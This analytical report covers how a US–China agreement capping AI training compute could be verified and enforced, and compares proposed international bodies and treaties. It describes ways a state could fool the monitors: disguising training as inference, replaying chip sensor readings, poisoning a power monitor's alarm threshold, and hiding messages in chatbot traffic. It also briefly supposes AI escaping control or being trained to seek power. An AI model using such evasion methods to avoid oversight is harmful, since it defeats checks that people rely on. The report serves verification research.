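Verification begins when each government declares its large data centres and the chips in them. Such a list would help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Future chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and a fast reply would show that it could not be far from the server that sent the signal. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

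New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If a factory refused to admit them, the parties could try to stop its production. A state could still divert chips in transit, and China's effort to make its own chips would give inspectors more factories to watch.

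Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research institute Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000. Many of these chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but inspectors could not assume that.

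Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites. They think inspectors may have to monitor even sites with a few thousand chips.

### Finding a hidden cluster

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 hidden chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years. The other side would have that long to find each cluster before it broke the ceiling.

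A cluster of 10,000 chips is also fairly conspicuous. It would draw roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, although Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10. The cooling equipment makes it stand out. The cluster can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and still need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

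The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip data centre look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

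Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The other government would also have to hand over honest records from its power companies.

A state that expects a search can make it harder by putting the cluster underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A cluster of that size would also be the most dangerous, because it could reach the ceiling in 29 days. Hiding a cluster requires builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

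### How better algorithms shrink the target

A fixed ceiling on compute weakens as researchers learn to get the same ability from less of it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that now takes nine times the permitted compute would fall within the limit in two years.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the ability that once took 10²⁶ | Time with 10,000 hidden chips | Time with 1,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to finish within a year |
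|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 7.9 years | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 2.6 years | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 320 days | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 107 days | 290 |

At first, a state that wanted to finish within a year would need a cluster close to the size that satellites can find. Three years later it would need about 290 chips, which draw less than half a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, so inspectors could not visit them all.

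A state that cheats can gain even more by waiting. With 1,000 chips, a state that started at once would finish in eight years. If it first waited two years for better algorithms, the run would take about 11 months, and it would finish in under three years overall. This assumes that its researchers learn of those algorithms, as they could if others keep publishing. The gain also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed fell by only half each year, 1,000 chips would still take about a year to finish a run that started in the third year.

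Negotiators could lower the ceiling each year to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters, which would affect more universities and companies. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four published proposals, whose starting ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A container of 100 chips could exceed the lowest of these in 290 days.

Tracking chips from the factory would not weaken in the same way. If inspectors knew where nearly every chip was, a state would struggle to assemble even 290 of them in secret. An agreement that began tracking early would therefore leave far fewer chips unaccounted for by the time clusters that small became dangerous.

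### Re-running samples of the declared work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what they are being used for. A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ useful operations in a year, so a prohibited training run of 10²⁶ operations would take up only 8% of its time, and the rest could be spent on permitted work.

One check is to repeat some of the work. The owner keeps records of its training runs, including copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors pick segments at random to run again on computers that both sides trust. If a segment produces the result in the records, it probably happened as described. When a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

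1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the owner disguised the forbidden 8% as other work, 36 checks would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. This assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it, but a skilled cheat might invent records that look right without having done the work. Baker and colleagues describe extra tests to catch invented records. AI chips also do not always produce identical results, so ordinary re-runs vary slightly, and a cheat could try to hide false results within that variation.

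Re-running also cannot reveal work that has no record. To find such work, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with some outside measure of everything the chips did, such as the power they used or the data they exchanged.

### How much power readings reveal

A power meter outside the chip is attractive because the owner cannot reprogram it. But the energy an operation uses depends on the type of number the chip is processing, the data and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this uncertainty allows. If honest work could cost anywhere from *r*_low to *r*_high units of energy per operation, and hidden work costs at least *r*_hidden, then, ignoring cooling and other overheads,

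hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden.

Suppose each unit of honest work uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of a resource, and each unit of hidden work uses 0.8. The owner can do its declared work at 0.8, claim that it used 1.2, and use the difference for hidden work equal to half the declared total. If inspectors narrow the honest range to between 1.00 and 1.05 by re-running the work, the most hidden work the owner can do falls to about 6% of the declared total. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

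Kimpson and his co-authors measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a worst case, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the worst case fell to 0.059 times capacity.

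Even 0.059 may be too loose for a very large data centre. An H100-class chip has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than twice its useful rate. If the A100 result also held for these chips, an operator with 100,000 of them could hide almost 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, nearly twice the ceiling. A sensor that measures only total energy would therefore have to be combined with another check.

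### Recognising training by its pattern

Training also produces a pattern in a chip's power use that sensors can detect. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training models, running finished models (inference) and doing work unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished these with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable because the chip updates the model after each round of calculation, and its power use dips while it waits for memory.

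Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the others, and it still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise scattered small updates to part of a model among long stretches of inference, and the program caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% reduction, a run that normally takes 290 days would take more than two and a half years.

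*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips' own sensors. Accuracy fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. A dishonest owner could also avoid detection without a disguise, because it controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

These programs have to be trained to recognize cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the reverse approach, in which the monitor is trained only on permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

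This monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. When Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training into the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. A state could cause the same failure by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording normal work. Inspectors would have to supervise those recordings and regularly test the monitor by running training of their own.

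False alarms would be a problem at full scale. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor and the rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips changing their behaviour at once, as happens in a large training run. Kimpson used one small model on one chip and did not test this.

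Another option is to monitor a whole data centre through its electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, presents a method for finding the repeating pattern of a large training run among smaller jobs. The researchers have tested it only on simulated power readings, which are less messy than those from a real site.

### Tapping the network

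Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, and a device called a tap, placed on the cables between them, could record some of it. Baker and colleagues think the best taps would sit next to every AI chip, but the hardware that connects chips is proprietary and manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but would miss much of the traffic.

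*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A device would compute a hash of all the data passing through, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later ask the owner for the original data behind a random sample of them. A secure facility would then check whether the declared work accounts for that data.

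The device is meant to stop the owner from sending a model trained inside the building out through the cables. It would not detect the training itself, and guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk. The device also would not alter the ordinary text that customers send to a chatbot, so the owner could hide messages in it. Cankaya and colleagues have written a specification but not built the device. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

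A simpler idea is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in training. Existing technology would need only minor changes. The method suits chips whose owner promises to use them only for inference, but would be far too restrictive for an owner who may still train models below the ceiling.

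### Checks inside the chip

In principle, a chip could keep the best record of its own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate listing the code and data for every model it helped to train. Inspectors would add up the certificates and compare the total with the ceiling.

A stronger version of the chip would block forbidden work, even in a hidden cluster. But a government that distrusts its rival is unlikely to install chips that the rival could switch off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, though each government would then have to trust that the others could not bypass the requirement.

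They also doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. A government that designed or manufactured the chips could also add weaknesses on purpose. Companies can fix some weaknesses with software updates, but hardware flaws may require new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

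A compromise is to attach a separate secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. If the estimate is right, this is one of the quickest technical options, but it would be too late for an agreement that had to begin in 2027.

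### Protecting each side's secrets

An inspector who can re-run the training of a country's AI model could also steal the model. Verification methods therefore have to limit what inspectors learn, or governments will face the trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented many arms-control agreements.

Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, so it would know the tests were genuine. The inspected side would control the room around them, search people as they left and block radio signals. Models and training data could enter, but only a short answer could leave, such as whether a run had stayed below the ceiling. As far as Baker and colleagues report, nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

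Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips, does something similar without a guarded room. It lets two parties run an agreed program on their encrypted data without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. All the parties wanted the pilot to work, so it did not show that the chips could resist a hostile intelligence service.

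The monitoring devices could contain spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues' device splits the light in an optical cable so that the owner can read everything the inspectors receive. Both sides could then check the device without trusting the same processor.

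### What employees could reveal

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini, not counting most of the workers who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could require every employee to meet inspectors regularly in private, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. It could also reward people who report a breach.

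These methods need no new technology and could expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the chips, forge the records or order the extra cooling equipment. But a state could confine a secret project to a small group of trusted people and threaten to harm their families if they spoke. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. A laboratory whose models do most of the research may have only a few dozen employees who know what it is training.

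Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other government's permission by intercepting messages, breaking into computers and recruiting informers, though these activities could increase the distrust that the agreement is supposed to manage. An agency may refuse to publish its evidence for fear of exposing a source, which would leave other countries to decide whether to believe its accusation without seeing the evidence.

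### What a ceiling on compute would miss

A state could stay below the ceiling and still develop a dangerous model, for example by distilling a larger model that it already has or can reach over the internet. Distillation might need only a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could examine the training data for AI-written text, but programs that detect such text can make mistakes, and developers also have legitimate reasons to train on it.

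Training after the main run is another gap. A developer can take a model from before the agreement and improve its reasoning with much less compute than it took to create. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft, sets a separate, lower ceiling for such training, at 10²³ FLOP according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A cluster of 1,000 H100-class chips could exceed that in about three days, so inspectors could enforce the ceiling only if they had already accounted for almost every small cluster in the country.

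The same difficulty affects limits on research and on how states use finished models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor virtually every cluster to be confident that nobody was using a model for banned research. Experiments too small for any compute limit to catch might also produce better algorithms, which would make every later run more efficient.

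Military sites may be the hardest gap to close politically. Armed forces will want some of their AI computers exempt from foreign inspection, and a government could use that exemption to hide a forbidden training run. Chip tracking could partly address this, because inspectors could count the chips entering exempt sites without learning what the chips did there, and the agreement could cap the total. To keep exempt chips from matching the original 10²⁶ run within a year, the cap could be no higher than about 7,900 H100-class chips at first. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, the cap would have to drop to about 290 chips after three years, which neither military is likely to accept.

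## International bodies and treaties proposed for AI

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it, so someone else has to decide whether it breaks an agreement and what should happen to the state responsible. Company leaders, researchers and campaigners have proposed several international bodies and treaties for making these decisions, but in December 2026 they existed only in essays, speeches and drafts. The American government preferred to stay ahead of China, and the two countries' dialogue on AI had no power to judge or punish anyone.

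### Altman's forum

At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. In June he and Pachocki wrote that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development to give safety work time to catch up, Gizmodo reported.

Altman described the plan more fully in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants the United States to lead a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make advanced AI available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules.

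That access is the main reason for a distrustful country to join. It would matter a great deal to a country that cannot build frontier models, but much less to China, whose models are only months behind and often free to download. The forum would therefore have the least to offer China, even though China's membership would matter most.

The IAEA, which Altman cites as proof that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. A similar body for AI might stop smaller countries from training dangerous models while the two leading countries kept training them. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

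Altman has not settled who would judge breaches of his forum's rules, and SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question. That week, analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

Hassabis and Amodei published their own plans for regulation at about the same time. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* finds that all three men want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to have the power to restrict access to the most dangerous ones. All three also want the United States to lead. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept the verdict of a body led by their main rival.

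### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition that would start with democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, approve new medicines together and defend one another with AI-guided drones and cyber defences. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression of its own people.

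Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive, and exclusion less so, until ideally the whole world belongs. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He names no court or inspection body to decide whether a member had broken the rules, though the other members could presumably stop sending it chips.

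His case rests on how much power he expects AI to give countries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If so, a country that distrusts China has a strong reason to join, because nothing it did later would make up for being on the losing side.

### The dispute at the G7

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis presented their ideas to G7 leaders in the French Alps in June 2026. Amodei called for an American-led coalition to control access to AI and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Altman disagreed, saying that once safeguards were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". He warned that the dangers of AI could become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands, and told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to companies like his.

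Like Amodei's plan, Altman's forum would withhold AI from countries that refused to follow its rules. The two plans differ in what a country would have to do to join. China could qualify for Altman's forum by following safety standards, but Amodei's plan would also require it to give up using AI for repression, which the Communist Party would probably see as a demand to weaken its own rule. Amodei distrusts Beijing's aims, so a Chinese promise to test models carefully would not satisfy him.

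Each plan also suits the business of the company that proposed it. OpenAI has a mass-market product and gains from wide access, while restrictions on Chinese developers would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors.

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, issued less than a week before the meeting, had worried America's allies, though nobody raised it directly in the talks. Both plans would make those allies more dependent on Washington, so an ally might want a guarantee of continued access before joining. Neither man has explained how to make a guarantee that a future president could not break.

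### How a coalition looks from outside

A coalition can reassure its members because they promise to supply one another with chips and defend any member that is attacked. The same promises would alarm a country outside it, such as China. AI-guided drones built to defend the coalition could also attack, so Chinese planners would have to prepare for this. Their preparations would confirm the members' fears, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

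China's reaction to a looser arrangement suggests how it would respond. After Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, the state-run newspaper China Daily called the companies' proposed coordination "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper also complained that a global framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily said that China and the United States should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

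Some people in allied countries are uneasy too. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, as objecting that a few powerful companies based in one country would set limits for everyone. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci says a study found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose. The study measured public opinion, not leaders' decisions, but leaders who have spent years denouncing a country may struggle to persuade voters to accept an agreement with it.

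Amodei could answer that Beijing was suspicious long before he proposed a coalition, and that democracies need protection whatever Beijing thinks. The coalition could still reduce the harm by separating its safety work from its military alliance. China could then exchange test results and incident reports with members without meeting their political conditions.

### Amodei's graded agreements with China

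By September, Amodei was proposing four levels of agreement with China, which The Times of Israel lists from easiest to hardest. The two countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. They could test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Finally, they could substantially slow or pause all AI development.

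The common tests could build on existing ones. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that China already requires most new public-facing models to pass tests before release. The tests mostly cover political and social dangers, such as deepfakes of leaders or the "wrong" statements about Taiwan. But Chinese officials have begun to worry about cybersecurity too, especially since Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks. A common test for hacking ability might therefore interest Beijing more than one for loss of control.

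Amodei argues that each country would give up little strategic advantage if AI self-improvement slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

One weakness of the comparison with nuclear arms control is that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built a "speedometer" for AI self-improvement, as The New Indian Express points out. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because they could not reliably detect them. By that precedent, a speed limit on self-improvement would have to wait for better verification.

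The speed limit would also affect the two countries differently. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 12 months instead of six to reach the level the United States has today. A missile cap left both superpowers with a deterrent, whereas this limit would keep China behind for longer. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as looser chip controls, which Amodei opposes.

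China may also see little need for a limit. Chan writes that Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. That might make them more willing to promise not to pursue it, but it gives them no reason to accept inspectors. The New Indian Express notes that in the KU Leuven model of the race, a trailing country stops trying to overtake a paused leader if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more to secure an agreement than tightening export controls.

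### Treaties that limit computing power

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Frontier models require far more computation than that, so frontier training would stop. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide, and would keep their AI chips where inspectors could monitor them.

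A technical body would check compliance. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its hardware. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, argues that nobody knows how to keep control of AI systems much more capable than people. Unlike nuclear weapons, which their owners decide whether to use, a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. A government that accepted this argument would have a reason to join the treaty even if it distrusted every other member, because it would gain nothing by building a superintelligence first.

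Few governments accept the argument, however. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", and Chan writes that Chinese leaders do not describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. For now, this disbelief may be a bigger obstacle to a ban than distrust.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and wrote a report for the US government on catastrophic AI risk, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators about a treaty between the United States and China. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the treaty would not happen on the present course. The US Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds vote, and neither country could yet verify that the other had stopped.

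Jeremie Harris and his brother expect a deal only after a disaster. Jeremie imagines an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. He expects that Trump and Xi would then meet and order a slowdown themselves, and he wants the United States to have means of enforcement ready. Trump could make such a deal without Senate approval, but a later president could cancel it just as easily. Rushed agreements often collapsed in the Intelligence Rising war games, so governments would do better to prepare inspections beforehand, even if they would agree to use them only after a crisis.

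### A joint laboratory

In a joint international laboratory, rivals would build advanced AI together, much as governments already share large physics laboratories. Each country's scientists would work inside the project and see what the others were doing, so a distrustful government would have less need for inspectors.

A joint laboratory would require the United States and China to share their best methods with each other, the same secrets that make inspections so contentious. Either country could also use what it learned to run a second project in secret, so the laboratory would need most of the checks that a treaty needs. It would also concentrate control of the technology, which was Musk's objection to Hassabis's plans.

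Middle powers have a different reason to pool resources. A country that cannot train frontier models has to depend on American or Chinese ones or do without. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues that countries working together could gain a say in the standards that shape their societies. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. On those figures, all countries other than the United States and China have about 10% combined, which is less than China alone. Working together, they could train useful models and test other countries' models, but would struggle to lead the race.

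A safety research laboratory would require less of its members. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states could cooperate on techniques for making AI safe, preventing severe misuse, and preparing society for advanced AI. A government could share this research without revealing its most capable model, but the research alone would not slow anyone's AI development.

### Staying ahead

The US government's policy is to stay ahead of China, which has the great advantage of not requiring anyone to trust Beijing. Anthropic supports both this policy and pacing. Its paper *2028* argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use, so the company wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for that AI.

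Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject three other arguments for racing. AI might cure diseases and enrich everyone, so each year of delay would deprive people of those benefits. Safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their research. And if AI can rapidly improve itself, a small lead could grow until the winner can dominate everyone else.

The two philosophers reply that a race would leave less time to study each generation of models. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long with each model before a better one replaced it. Companies would also move people and computers from safety work to the race.

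They add that a very advanced system might defeat one several generations older but not one only slightly behind. Amodei's own figures support this, since he imagines a country three years behind as helpless but says the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Theft would also be hard to prevent. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

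If self-improvement did turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, it would also make AI harder to control. The winner might then have no advantage, because nobody would be directing the system. This objection is weaker for readers who expect researchers to find a reliable way to align fast-improving models, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody knows how much work that would take.

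### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another option, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which requires no signed agreement. Each state would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, because such a project might escape control or let its owner dominate everyone else. The state would start with secret sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centre with missiles. If every government believed the threat, none would start such a project.

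The plan suits distrustful states because each judges for itself whether a rival has gone too far, and no international body can veto its response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could slow the most advanced projects for a while and give researchers time to find better safeguards, but they see serious problems with it.

Sabotage would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or designing faster chips. These advances might eventually let a state build a dangerous model without a large data centre, leaving its rivals no obvious target. Companies may also learn to defend themselves against sabotage and hacking, perhaps with AI's help, so that rivals could stop them only with missiles. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model could then start a war, possibly a nuclear one.

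The threat also works only if both governments agree about the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is far away may ignore a warning because it does not expect the other side to risk a war. Governments that rely on AI to hold off rivals may train it to seek power, which could make it harder to control.

The two philosophers do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they are unsure which is more dangerous. Deterrence would also require verification, because a state has to know what is happening in a rival's data centre before it can decide whether to attack it, and poor information would make mistakes more likely.

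Supporters of a treaty also have to consider the use of force. Shapira asked the Harris brothers whether the United States should prepare to bomb rogue data centres. Jeremie Harris said he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on this point because "certain things don't have to be said".

| Arrangement | Who would judge a breach | What would follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
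| Altman's forum | Not settled | Loss of access to advanced AI | A company leader's proposal |
| Amodei's coalition | Not settled, but probably its members | Probably loss of shared chips and protection | A company leader's proposal, though American chip controls already do part of it |
| Amodei's agreements with China | Not settled | Not settled | Neither government has publicly adopted the list; they have only a dialogue and an incident channel |
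| MIRI's treaty | Members, with help from a technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | A draft by researchers |
| Joint laboratory | Probably the states that run it | Probably expulsion | A proposal |
| Staying ahead | Nobody, as there is no agreement | Nothing | American government policy |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state for itself | Sabotage, cyberattacks, then missiles | A proposal that no government has publicly adopted |

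### Small steps or a full treaty

Two governments that distrust each other could begin with small reciprocal steps. One might report an incident, for example, and continue only if the other reciprocated. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and the partial test ban followed in August. Such steps don't need a Senate vote, and a government loses little if the other doesn't reciprocate.

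The Korea Times suggests building on the existing talks between the two countries' economic officials, which deal with financial stability and misuse of AI. Those talks could also cover loss of control, recursive self-improvement and ways to keep a crisis from escalating. The newspaper expects promises among companies to lead gradually to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

Small steps may take too long. The superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground for decades after the 1963 treaty, so an agreement limited to what is easy to check can let an arms race continue. Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve. A full treaty could address the race directly and let countries trade concessions across issues, such as accepting inspections in return for looser chip controls. But negotiators would have to settle everything at once, including verification methods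 that nobody has yet tested outside a laboratory.

The United States and China could make a later treaty easier to check by declaring their largest data centres and starting to track new chips. They could take these small steps without agreeing to any limit on training, and would give up little if the dialogue then failed. Exchanging general safety principles would be easier to arrange but would not make a treaty easier to check.

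### Must the companies agree first?

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI will work with other companies on common standards "with or without government support". He also wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Amodei likewise starts his plan with companies, but says its steps need not happen strictly in order.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments not to adopt any plan that needs Altman's consent, because a company should not be able to veto a halt to its own work. The page also calls most of the leading executives untrustworthy. It makes a partial exception for Hassabis, the only one its writers have seen consistently keep his word, though they have little confidence in that judgement.

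Governments do not legally need the companies' agreement. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June without it, and Beijing has even more power over Chinese developers. Washington may not need Beijing's agreement to begin a slowdown, either, if ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

Agreements between companies can still serve as trials for a law or treaty, but they become harmful if governments refuse to act without them, because the least willing company could then delay everyone.
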